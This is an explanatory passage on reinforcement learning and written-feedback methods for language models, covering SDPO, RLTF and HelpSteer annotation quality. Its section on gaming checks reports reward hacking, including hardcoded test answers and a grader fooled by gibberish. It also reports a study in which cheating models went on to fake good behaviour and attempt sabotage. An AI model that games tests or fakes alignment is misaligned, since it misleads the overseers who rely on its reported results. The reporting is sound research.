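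Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards instead, which measure the consequences of an action. People can still supply them. If someone eats a cake and reports that it was tasty, the report is grounded, while an expert's opinion of the recipe is not. In the averaging example, a user who approves the code after reading it is prejudging it, while one who runs it on a week of readings and then complains is reporting a consequence. The important difference is whether the judgment comes before or after the result, so developers could improve human ratings by showing raters the results before they judge.

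An automatic reward isn't always grounded either. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, a method that uses GRPO to train a model to repair software. The reward measures how closely the model's code change matches a human programmer's. A better repair that looks different would score badly, so the reward is still limited by human performance even though no person rates the repairs.

The best evidence for Silver and Sutton's view comes from systems whose success can be checked exactly, by the rules of a game or by a proof checker. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, generated another 100 million while interacting with a proof checker, and then reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But Silver and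 Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind didn't extend to open-ended problems with less well-defined rewards.

Silver and Sutton expect agents to make that leap because the world provides so many signals, including exam results, heart rate, profit and error rates. But each one measures only part of what people want. For example, a language tutor could raise a student's exam results by drilling old papers, without improving the student's conversation. Their list also includes "likes". The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery used a similar signal, ratings that users gave after reading the answer.

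One proposed solution is a reward function that combines several signals according to the user's goal and changes when the user is dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a lot of independent learning. Human approval would again be the top-level goal, although users would judge results instead of plans. They would have to notice that a tutor was only drilling exam papers before they could correct it.

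Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that powerful future systems may rely much more on reinforcement learning. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to make such systems follow human commands or care about human welfare. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act independently for long periods.

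The case for feedback from an environment is strongest for tasks whose consequences people predict badly but can measure well. It doesn't show that this feedback can replace human judgment when the goal itself is hard to measure.

### Learning from how people use a product

Companies can already collect signals from their products, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggested piece of code. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the maker of the code editor Cursor gives an example with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the average reward for making a suggestion is

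$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The policy therefore gets the most reward on average by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

The programmer gives this feedback as part of ordinary work. But programmers usually accept code before they see its consequences. A programmer may accept the two-line averaging function in a second and discover the crash a week later. A higher acceptance rate therefore shows that the model better predicts what programmers will accept, but not necessarily that the code is better.

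Developers could also record whether the code is still there a month later. That signal reflects more of the code's consequences, but it arrives later and is harder to interpret. The programmer may have deleted the function because it crashed or because the project no longer needed averages.

### One result for a long attempt

Neither a test result nor an accepted suggestion identifies which steps led to the outcome, a problem known as credit assignment. Karpathy criticised outcome rewards in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He described a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and gets three right. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more probable, including wrong turns the model later abandoned. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who had solved the problem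 would instead review which parts of the work had gone well.

Averaging over many attempts reduces this problem. Take the group of eight with two successes, and suppose a certain step appears in a fraction $a$ of successful attempts and a fraction $b$ of failed ones. The average total push on that step is

$$2(1.73)a - 6(0.58)b \approx 3.46(a - b)$$

A useful step that is more common in successes than in failures becomes more probable, while the probability of a wrong turn that is equally common in both does not change on average. The method can therefore find useful steps, but it needs many attempts to distinguish them from coincidences. Karpathy's complaint was mainly about this noise, and he agreed that reinforcement learning improves on imitation and can find solutions that people might never think of.

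Developers can also score each step of a solution. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores the steps, and each token's advantage is the sum of the scores for the steps that end after it. But scoring steps requires someone or something to judge unfinished solutions. Karpathy recalled training against a language model that graded solutions, until the policy's score suddenly became almost perfect. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the grader had never seen in training and rated as correct. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to this kind of exploitation.

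*Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a signal based on agreement between attempts in the same group, with no outside grader. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the method beat ordinary GRPO by 6 percentage points on single attempts and took almost the same training time, though the size of the improvement is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.6 points). It was also 3.7 points better than a version of GRPO that added a language model's scores to the reward.

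In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. He estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. A pass or failure provides at most one bit for a whole attempt, which is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens and at most a millionth of a bit per token for an attempt of a million. Ord concludes that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

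A pass/fail result carries at most one bit, when the policy passes half the time. At a 1% pass rate, the result is nearly always a failure and carries only about 0.08 bits on average. Wasted groups and Ord's estimate thus reflect the same problem, which is that a predictable result provides very little information.

Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on the information a model could receive, not measurements of what it learns. Some bits are also more useful than others. A person who asks for a program nearly always cares whether it works, while much of what a model learns from web text is the exact wording of forgettable comments. Partial scores could provide more than one bit, and so could the error messages that many failed tests produce, if training uses them.

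The estimate is also per hour of computing, not per hour of human work. A person choosing between two long attempts also provides at most one bit, and has to read both. Once a person has written a test, it can score millions of attempts. Training on outcomes can therefore use computing very inefficiently and still save a lot of human labour.

Ord suggests that reinforcement learning works so well despite these numbers because it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a little about almost everything. DeepSeek's results partly fit this explanation. Training focused on reasoning greatly improved mathematics and code but did little for benchmarks of user preferences. However, R1-Zero also did well on science questions, so the benefits weren't confined to the subjects with automatic checks.

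### Missing checks and wrong checks

Many goals have no reliable check, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives writing as an example. For such tasks, DeepSeek had people create examples for the model to imitate and used reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

A check can also be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems with tests for each solution. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. The 59.4% rate may not hold for the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models found difficult. OpenAI also found faulty checks in a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it audited in 2026.

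These benchmarks measure models, but the same fault would also harm training. Suppose a test requires an exact error message that the task never mentions. In most groups, every attempt will fail, and the model will learn nothing from them. If one attempt happens to use the right words, it gets a large positive advantage, while equally good attempts in its group become less probable.

Tests that are too easy cause the opposite problem by passing incorrect attempts, and they do the most harm on hard tasks, where few attempts are correct. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and the test passes all of those and rejects 98% of the incorrect ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 correct ones and 198 incorrect ones pass, so about two thirds of the attempts that training reinforces are wrong.

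### When models game the check

A policy can learn to exploit a weak test. If the tests for the averaging function use only the list 2, 4, 9 and an empty list, the policy can write a function that returns 5 for the first and `None` for the second without computing an average. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. It is especially likely on difficult tasks, because genuine attempts rarely pass and so have a low average advantage, while a trick that always passes gets a positive advantage whenever the rest of the group fails.

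Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures may miss tasks it could have completed honestly. METR doesn't consider the resulting estimates robust.

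In the comments on his 2025 post, Byrnes guessed that AI companies would soon use ordinary debugging to stop models such as OpenAI's o3 from flagrantly lying and cheating. Another commenter expected fixes to work in every case developers tested, but then fail in more extreme ones. METR's result suggests that the problem was at least more persistent than Byrnes guessed.

Learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in real programming environments they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to exit the program with a success code before the tests could report a failure.

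The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake good behaviour and attempt sabotage when working on code, none of which the training had rewarded. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. The study shows that reward hacking can lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. It doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers had taught the model the tricks and chosen vulnerable environments.

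Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider effects. More surprisingly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented them too. The model still learned to cheat on the tests, but the behaviour no longer spread to other situations. Only the written instructions had changed, not the tests or rewards.

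## How can written feedback change a model?

A written comment such as "Some of my lists are empty. Return `None` for those" provides neither the answer to imitate that supervised fine-tuning needs nor the reward that reinforcement learning needs.

If a developer adds the comment to the prompt, a capable model will fix the averaging function. But the model's parameters stay the same, so the next user who asks for an averaging function may get the version that crashes.

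Rewarding the model for using the comment doesn't necessarily make it better at solving problems without one either. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, gave a model two attempts at each logic puzzle, with a written critique in between, and rewarded both attempts. After training, the model solved 64% of test puzzles on its second attempt but 35% on its first. A model trained without critiques solved 37% in a single attempt.

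Researchers have tried turning written feedback into more detailed rewards, revised answers for the model to imitate, changes in the probability of each token, or text for the model to predict.

### Rewards for marked errors

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) kept the usual RLHF procedure but replaced the single reward for a whole answer with several narrower ones. Workers read a model's answers to factual questions and marked three kinds of error: irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable facts, and missing information. The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each kind of error.

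The relevance model scores each part of a sentence, the factual model scores each sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer because missing information can't be tied to a specific part of the text.

PPO receives each reward at the last token of the passage it applies to. Leaving out the KL penalty, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j)$$

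$R_k(x, y, j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to passage $j$, and $w_k$ is the weight the developer puts on that kind of error. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ equals 1 at the passage's last token and 0 everywhere else.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether water boils faster at high altitudes. The model wrongly answers that it takes longer, then correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. A single reward of −0.35 penalizes both sentences. With separate rewards, the first sentence gets −0.5 for accuracy and the second gets +0.5.

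They also ran an experiment on toxic language that tests the effect of reward placement almost in isolation. An existing classifier scored how toxic a text was, from 0 to 1. One policy received a single reward for its whole output, equal to 1 minus the score. The other received a reward after every sentence, equal to the fall in the score since the previous sentence. If two sentences raise the score from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.6, the sentence rewards are −0.1 and −0.5, which add up to −0.6, while the single reward would be 0.4. The sentence rewards always add up to 1 less than the single reward, so both methods rank whole texts in the same order.

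Rewarding each sentence still reduced toxicity more than rewarding each output as a whole. For each prompt, the researchers took the highest toxicity score among four outputs, then averaged these scores across prompts. The original model, GPT-2, scored 0.192, the policy with one reward per output scored 0.130, and the policy with a reward per sentence scored 0.081. The per-sentence policy also learned in fewer training steps and wrote more fluently. This is good evidence that locating an error helps with credit assignment, though only for a small model writing passages of at most 48 tokens. The per-sentence rewards required no additional human labels, only more calls to the classifier.

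For the factual questions, workers took about six minutes either to mark the errors in one answer or to compare four answers. Wu and colleagues report that the marked errors led to better policies in all three categories. Workers also agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better overall, although they often disagreed about where an error began and ended.

### Asking which features matter

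A person can also give reasons for a choice without pointing to a place in the answer. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use the example of choosing mushrooms. They ask people which of two mushrooms they prefer, and also which colour, shape or weight they prefer. The reward model learns from both questions through a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comparison}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}$$

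Both parts use the Bradley–Terry formula, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

The method can also learn from what people leave out. If someone says they prefer one mushroom to another for its colour and shape, weight probably doesn't matter to them. The developer can therefore swap the two mushrooms' weights and keep the same preference label, which gives a new comparison without asking another question.

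A written explanation could help when the averaging function that handles empty lists is also the longer one in every comparison. The comparisons alone then can't rule out a preference for length. If the user says they chose a function because it returns `None` for an empty list, the developer can add comment lines to the version that crashes until it is longer. The user should still prefer the function that returns `None`, so the new pair rules out length as the explanation.

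Peng and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, choosing mushrooms and booking flights. It learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, and in a user study the extra questions didn't significantly increase people's effort. But the rewards in these tasks were weighted sums of known features. Changing one feature of a text without changing the rest is much harder, as *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* acknowledges with the example of toxicity. People may also give only their main reason, so a feature they don't mention could still matter to them.

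Marked errors and feature preferences both become numbers. A low accuracy score shows that a sentence is wrong but doesn't contain the correct fact. Song and colleagues make the same objection to a method that converts written comments into rewards for parts of an answer.

### Imitating a revised answer

An early way to keep more of the comment's content was to have a model act on it, then train on the result. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, called their version Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). After a person has commented on a model's answer, it has three steps:

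1. A language model reads the prompt, the answer and the comment, and writes several revisions.
2. A language model picks the revision that best incorporates the comment.
3. The developer fine-tunes the original model to give the chosen revision in response to the original prompt.

The third step leaves out the comment. For the averaging function, the model would get only the original request and a version that returns `None`, so it would learn to write the better function without being told about empty lists.

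Scheurer and colleagues applied ILF to summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators wrote up to 5,000 comments, each about the most important shortcoming of one summary. The resulting model was at least as good as one trained on ideal summaries that the same annotators had written. However, using a reward model trained on comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries worked better than one round of ILF. Combining the two methods worked best, and evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones about 50.8% of the time.

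ILF depends on a model that can understand and apply the comment. In a simple test, models had to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a version with 6.7 billion. Much smaller models can now follow such instructions.

The second step was also weak. Human evaluators preferred the model's chosen revision to a random one 56% of the time (±3 points), but they preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time. Some of ILF's improvement may therefore have come from writing several revisions and selecting among them, rather than from following the comments.

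### Judging the original answer in hindsight

In ILF, a model has to write a new answer before it can learn from a comment. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) removes this step with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which works like the distillation from users' replies described earlier. The model writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$, and the environment returns feedback $f$, such as an error message. The same model, with the feedback in its prompt, then acts as the teacher for its original answer.

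For a possible next token $v$ at position $t$, the training signal is

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. The signal is positive if the feedback makes the token more probable, negative if it makes the token less probable, and zero if it makes no difference.

Suppose the averaging function crashes and the environment returns `ZeroDivisionError: division by zero`, along with the empty list that caused it. With some invented probabilities, the signals might look like this:

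| Position in the original code | Possible next token | Probability without the message | Probability with the message | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the function body | `return` | 90% | 30% | −1.10 |
| Start of the function body | `if` | 5% | 65% | +2.56 |
| After `return` | `sum` | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| After `len(numbers)` | End of line | 90% | 50% | −0.59 |
| After `len(numbers)` | `if` | 5% | 45% | +2.20 |

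The last row is there because Python also lets a programmer put the check at the end of the `return` line. SDPO makes `if` more probable in both places, even though the model never wrote it. GRPO would give every token of the failed function the same negative advantage. Calculating the new probabilities is also much faster than generating another answer.

The error message doesn't mention `None`, so the model might favour a check that returns 0. A comment could show that the check should return `None`, and so could another attempt that passes a test requiring it. If any attempt in the group has passed, SDPO includes it in the teacher's prompt as an example of a correct solution. The standard prompt includes the error message only if no attempt has passed, in which case GRPO gets no learning signal.

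Because the learner and teacher share parameters, a bad update to the learner can also damage the teacher. When Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher change as quickly as the learner, training eventually broke down, and accuracy never exceeded 36.1%. Keeping the teacher fixed gave 48.8%, and letting it change slowly gave about 50%.

### What SDPO gained from feedback

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench v6 benchmark. The model, Qwen3-8B, started at 27.9% accuracy and reached 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

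The model trained on the same 131 problems used to measure its accuracy. During training it received the results of a random half of the tests, but its score depended on all of them. The comparison with GRPO is fair because both methods had the same advantage, but the result doesn't show how much either improved on unfamiliar problems.

Other experiments, on science and tool use, kept the training and test questions separate. The teacher had no error messages to learn from, only successful attempts. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although SDPO did worse in biology. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's across the tasks. Part of SDPO's advantage therefore comes from making better use of successful attempts and doesn't depend on written feedback.

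A further experiment on the programming problems varied what the teacher saw:

| Information in the teacher's prompt | Learner's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error messages and other test output | 39.9% |
| Successful attempts | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the learner's original attempt | 44.5% |

These runs were shorter than the main ones, so the figures aren't exactly comparable with GRPO's 41.2%. Still, error messages alone gave no clear advantage. They helped when combined with successful attempts, probably because successful attempts are more useful but aren't available for the hardest problems. Adding the original attempt to the prompt made the teacher more likely to repeat it.

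SDPO still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged the signals over each answer, so that every token got the same value. Using a separate signal for each token improved its results further.

Hübotter and colleagues also tried a method close to ILF, fine-tuning the model on correct answers that the teacher wrote after seeing the feedback. This reached 42.7% and required twice as many generated answers as SDPO. The two methods differ much as behaviour cloning and DAgger do. Fine-tuning trains the model on complete correct answers, while SDPO teaches it what to change at the points its own answer reached.

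In tests on nine very hard problems, each run gave a method up to 2,750 attempts at a single problem. SDPO, which updated the model after each batch of 16 attempts, found a solution in 53.2% of runs. Repeated sampling from the unchanged model succeeded in 41.5%, and keeping past feedback in the prompt succeeded in 35.6%. GRPO couldn't have started learning until it found a first solution.

On most of these hard problems, the teacher couldn't write a correct solution at the start, even with the feedback. Learning from its judgments still moved the model towards one, because a model can identify the step that caused a crash without being able to solve the whole problem. But nine problems are a small sample, and the researchers included only those that at least one of the three methods had solved.

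SDPO also needs a model that can interpret feedback. Its advantage over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The largest model in the main comparison had 8 billion parameters, so these results don't establish how much the strongest current models would gain.

Kleine Buening and colleagues found gains with users' replies, which suggests that the method can also work without error messages or an automatic check.

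### Learning from a second attempt

Song and colleagues also train a model to answer questions without feedback, but they have it write a second attempt during training. The model answers a question, a critic comments on the answer, and the model tries again. Their method, RLTF-SD (reinforcement learning from text feedback with self-distillation), then trains the model to give good second attempts in response to the original question alone.

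Unlike ILF, RLTF-SD also learns from second attempts that fail, so it requires a standard for deciding which attempts count as better than expected. GRPO would compare each second attempt with the average of the second attempts in its group. But if helpful critiques lead every second attempt in a group to succeed, all of them match the average and the policy learns nothing from that group. With groups of eight and a 95% success rate after the critique, this would happen in about two thirds of groups.

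RLTF-SD therefore compares second attempts with the average reward of the first attempts:

$$A_i = R(x, y_i^{\text{second}}) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_j^{\text{first}})$$

If two of eight first attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Each successful second attempt then gets an advantage of +0.75, even if all eight succeed, and each failure gets −0.25. The signal disappears only when every first attempt already passes, which makes the critique unnecessary.

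The policy wrote its second attempts after seeing the critique, and might almost never have written them without it. In principle, training should correct for this by weighting each attempt by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. Over a long answer, this ratio becomes extreme. On one set of mathematics problems, its natural logarithm averaged about 142 in absolute value, a factor of more than $10^{60}$. Song and colleagues therefore left out the correction. This makes the updates biased, but in their experiments it gave more stable training and better results than limiting the ratio.

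### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues' other method, RLTF-FM (for "feedback modeling"), trains the policy to predict what the critic will write. It adds another term to ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} = -\log \pi(c \mid x, y)$$

where $c$ is the critique of answer $y$. For the averaging function, the model would learn to follow the two-line version with a comment such as "This crashes on an empty list."

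Learning to criticise an answer can help a model write a better one, probably because the model uses the same parameters for both tasks. For example, to predict the comment that a function fails on an empty list, the model has to represent the difference between code that handles an empty list and code that doesn't, and it can use the same information when it writes code.

The model can also learn from a full critique of every failed attempt. With rewards alone, a policy that succeeds on 1% of attempts needs on the order of 100 attempts to estimate even one component of the direction in which to change its parameters. Song and colleagues prove that predicting critiques can change parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect. The proof covers a simplified model early in training and doesn't show that these changes lead to higher rewards.

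Because the policy learns to write critiques, it can also criticise and revise its own answers after training, with no outside critic. In tests of up to five rounds, this improved the answers, mostly in the first few rounds.

Another approach, from *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trains the model to write an answer that would receive a given comment, rather than to predict the comment from the answer. After training, the user asks for an answer that would receive praise.

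### Results on puzzles and mathematics

Song and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the policy and the much larger Qwen3-235B as the critic. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt, without a critique. "GRPO, two attempts" means training that rewards both attempts and puts the critique in the prompt for the second.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
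|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath problems | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

In Knights and Knaves, the model has to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. In Binary Matrix, it has to find the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, and in Shortest Path it has to find a route around obstacles. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition math problems.

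The gains were large on two puzzles and much smaller in mathematics. On Binary Matrix, ordinary reinforcement learning with critiques in the prompt did almost as well as the new methods, so special methods for learning from feedback aren't always necessary. On AIME, a harder competition, the new methods beat GRPO by at most a few percentage points, and each of the test's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points.

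In another experiment, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. RLTF-SD then did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. This shows that the content of the critiques helped, beyond the extra attempt and the training method. Ordinary GRPO did about equally well on first attempts at Knights and Knaves with either kind of feedback, which fits the earlier finding that GRPO doesn't learn well from critiques.

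### How much did the critic teach?

A detailed critique can explain a mistake, but it can also give away the solution. Song and colleagues' published critic prompt includes the problem and the policy's attempt, but not a reference answer. However, the critic is much larger than the policy and can often solve the problem itself, and its instructions asked for concrete hints.

Some of the published critiques contain some or all of the solution. In a Shortest Path example, the policy answered that no route existed, and the critic listed every square on the correct route. In a mathematics example, the policy used the right method but added two numbers incorrectly, and the critic supplied the correct sum. In both cases, the policy could succeed on its second attempt by copying from the critique. The experiment that replaced critiques with "correct" or "incorrect" removed both the explanation and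 the solution, so it can't separate their effects.

Song and colleagues don't compare learning from critiques with ordinary distillation, in which the developer has the large model solve the same training problems and fine-tunes the small one on its solutions. If distillation worked just as well, critiques would mainly be another way of transferring the larger model's knowledge.

Their results suggest that copying individual answers doesn't fully explain the gains. Before training, a critique raised the policy's accuracy from 37.6% to 58.3% on MATH500, but only from 5.8% to 11.9% on Knights and Knaves puzzles. If the policy had mostly memorised the corrected answers, it should have improved more on mathematics, but the large gains came on the puzzles, where one procedure solves every new example. Song and colleagues also attribute the difference partly to how closely the training problems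 resemble the test problems.

In mathematics, much of the critic's help didn't carry over to new problems. After RLTF-SD training on the DAPO problems, the policy solved 54.8% of MATH500 problems on its first attempt and 72.5% after a critique. The policy still lacked knowledge or skill that the critic could supply for a particular problem.

SDPO gives cleaner evidence that feedback can help without a stronger teacher, because its programming feedback came from tests and the model's own successful attempts, not from a larger model. Hübotter and colleagues argue that SDPO does substantially better than methods that imitate the teacher's revised answers, and they count Song and colleagues' work among those methods. But the version they tested trained only on successful revisions. RLTF-SD also learns from failures, and Song and colleagues found that training on successes alone worked less well.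 It is therefore still unclear whether SDPO or RLTF-SD works better.

Song and colleagues point out that a model in use can often get error messages by running the code it writes. Human comments usually aren't available then, so learning from them during training matters more.

### When the feedback is wrong

Suppose a critic recommends returning 0 for an empty list, but the user's test requires `None`. ILF would choose the revision that follows this advice most closely and train the model to imitate it. If the advice made the teacher more likely to return 0, SDPO would make the model more likely to return 0 too, because the signal for each token comes from the feedback and not from the test. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to learn through SDPO when the feedback is misleading.

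RLTF-SD offers more protection against bad advice because the test also scores the second attempt. A function that returns 0 fails the test, gets a negative advantage and becomes less likely. RLTF-FM would still learn to predict the bad advice, but its ordinary reinforcement learning would continue to favour functions that pass.

Developers can add a similar safeguard to SDPO by combining its signal with GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues found that this helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model, whose judgments were less reliable, but slightly reduced the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model. Their environment returned real test results, so the effects might differ with feedback from people who make mistakes.

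The safeguard depends on the quality of the test. In one of Song and colleagues' Knights and Knaves examples, the critic correctly objected that the policy had assumed without proof that one character was truthful. The policy's second attempt gave an answer consistent with all five characters' statements but never derived it. The policy wrote that it would look for contradictions, then stated the result. A check of the final answer would reward all of that text, including the empty steps.

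When a task has no reliable test, the reward has to come from a judge. Song and colleagues also trained the policy to write stories, which scored 8.8 out of 10 with RLTF-SD and 6.8 with GRPO. A language model gave those scores, so the improvement could partly reflect the judge's tastes. If the critic and the judge share a mistaken idea of good writing, the policy will follow the critic's bad advice in its second attempt and earn a higher reward for it.

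## What does each kind of feedback cost, and how reliable is it?

Writing a comment on the averaging function takes longer than choosing between two versions of it, and a rater can make mistakes in either task. Whether the comment is worth the extra time depends on what raters charge, how often they agree and how much of their work passes quality control.

NVIDIA has published unusually detailed quality-control figures for HelpSteer, its series of human-feedback datasets. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) collected people's scores for chat models' answers, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) added comparisons of the same answers. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) collected written comments and edits, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) released the comparisons that went with them.

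### Measured times, prices and agreement

HelpSteer's developers measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Two raters who pick the same answer 73% of the time, when chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.46. HelpSteer uses a weighted version for scales with several steps, where a four-step disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-step disagreement.

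| Feedback | Study | Time per item | Price per item | Agreement | Skill required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two short clips | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | About 4 seconds | 0.7 cents at the US minimum wage | | A short description of the task |
| Comparison of four answers | Wu and colleagues, 2023 | 6 minutes | | | |
| Comparison of chat answers | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | | | 73% of choices | A screening test |
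| Comparison of chat answers | HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | | | κ 0.49 raw, 0.88 filtered | Fluent English |
| Comparison of chat answers | HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | | | κ 0.89 filtered | A relevant degree for science, work experience for code, fluency for other languages |
| Score for helpfulness | HelpSteer2, 2024 | | | κ 0.47 at first, 0.79 filtered | Fluent English |
| Marked errors in one answer | Wu and colleagues, 2023 | 6 minutes | | Higher than for comparisons | |
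| Edit | HelpSteer3, 2025 | | | | Specialists for science, code and other languages |
| Demonstration (one long answer) | Earlier project cited by Wu and colleagues, 2023 | 15 minutes | | | |
| Written comment | HelpSteer3, 2025 | | | | Specialists for science, code and other languages |
| Automatic check | DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | | 4 cents per attempt, including training | | A known answer or a set of tests |

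The time a comparison takes depends mostly on what the rater has to read or watch. Wu and colleagues' workers compared four answers at a time, which form six pairs, and spent about a minute per pair. That is roughly 15 times as long as Christiano and colleagues' raters spent comparing two clips. Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, and writing a long answer took about 15 minutes.

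Prices vary even more. Scale AI, which recruited most of the HelpSteer raters, sets pay based on the project, the expertise required and the local cost of living.

The average HelpSteer3 comment is 438 characters, or about 75 words. Typing it takes around two minutes at 40 words a minute, and the rater also has to read the answer and check its facts.

### What quality control removes

One rater's judgment is not very reliable. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If every comparison has one right answer and raters make mistakes independently, each rater chose correctly about 84% of the time.

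Agreement is lower in some newer datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons. In about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Kappa was 0.39 for preferences calculated from HelpSteer2's scores.

NVIDIA reached much higher figures by training raters and discarding much of their work. For the original dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters took a course that ended with a test on 35 answers. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 raters scored answers on a five-point scale. At least three people scored each answer, and two more scored it if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points.

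Raters' agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after NVIDIA clarified its guidelines, reviewers checked every score at least twice, Scale AI removed unreliable raters, and the developers kept only the three closest scores for each sample. It rose to 0.79 after the developers dropped samples where those scores still differed by more than two points. About half of the annotations never reached the final dataset, so each usable one cost about twice the price of a single annotation, not counting the reviews.

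Filtering also raised agreement on the comparisons, which was 0.49 in the raw data. Keeping the three closest ratings and dropping the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement raised it to 0.84. Removing the 22% of samples whose average was a tie raised it to 0.88.

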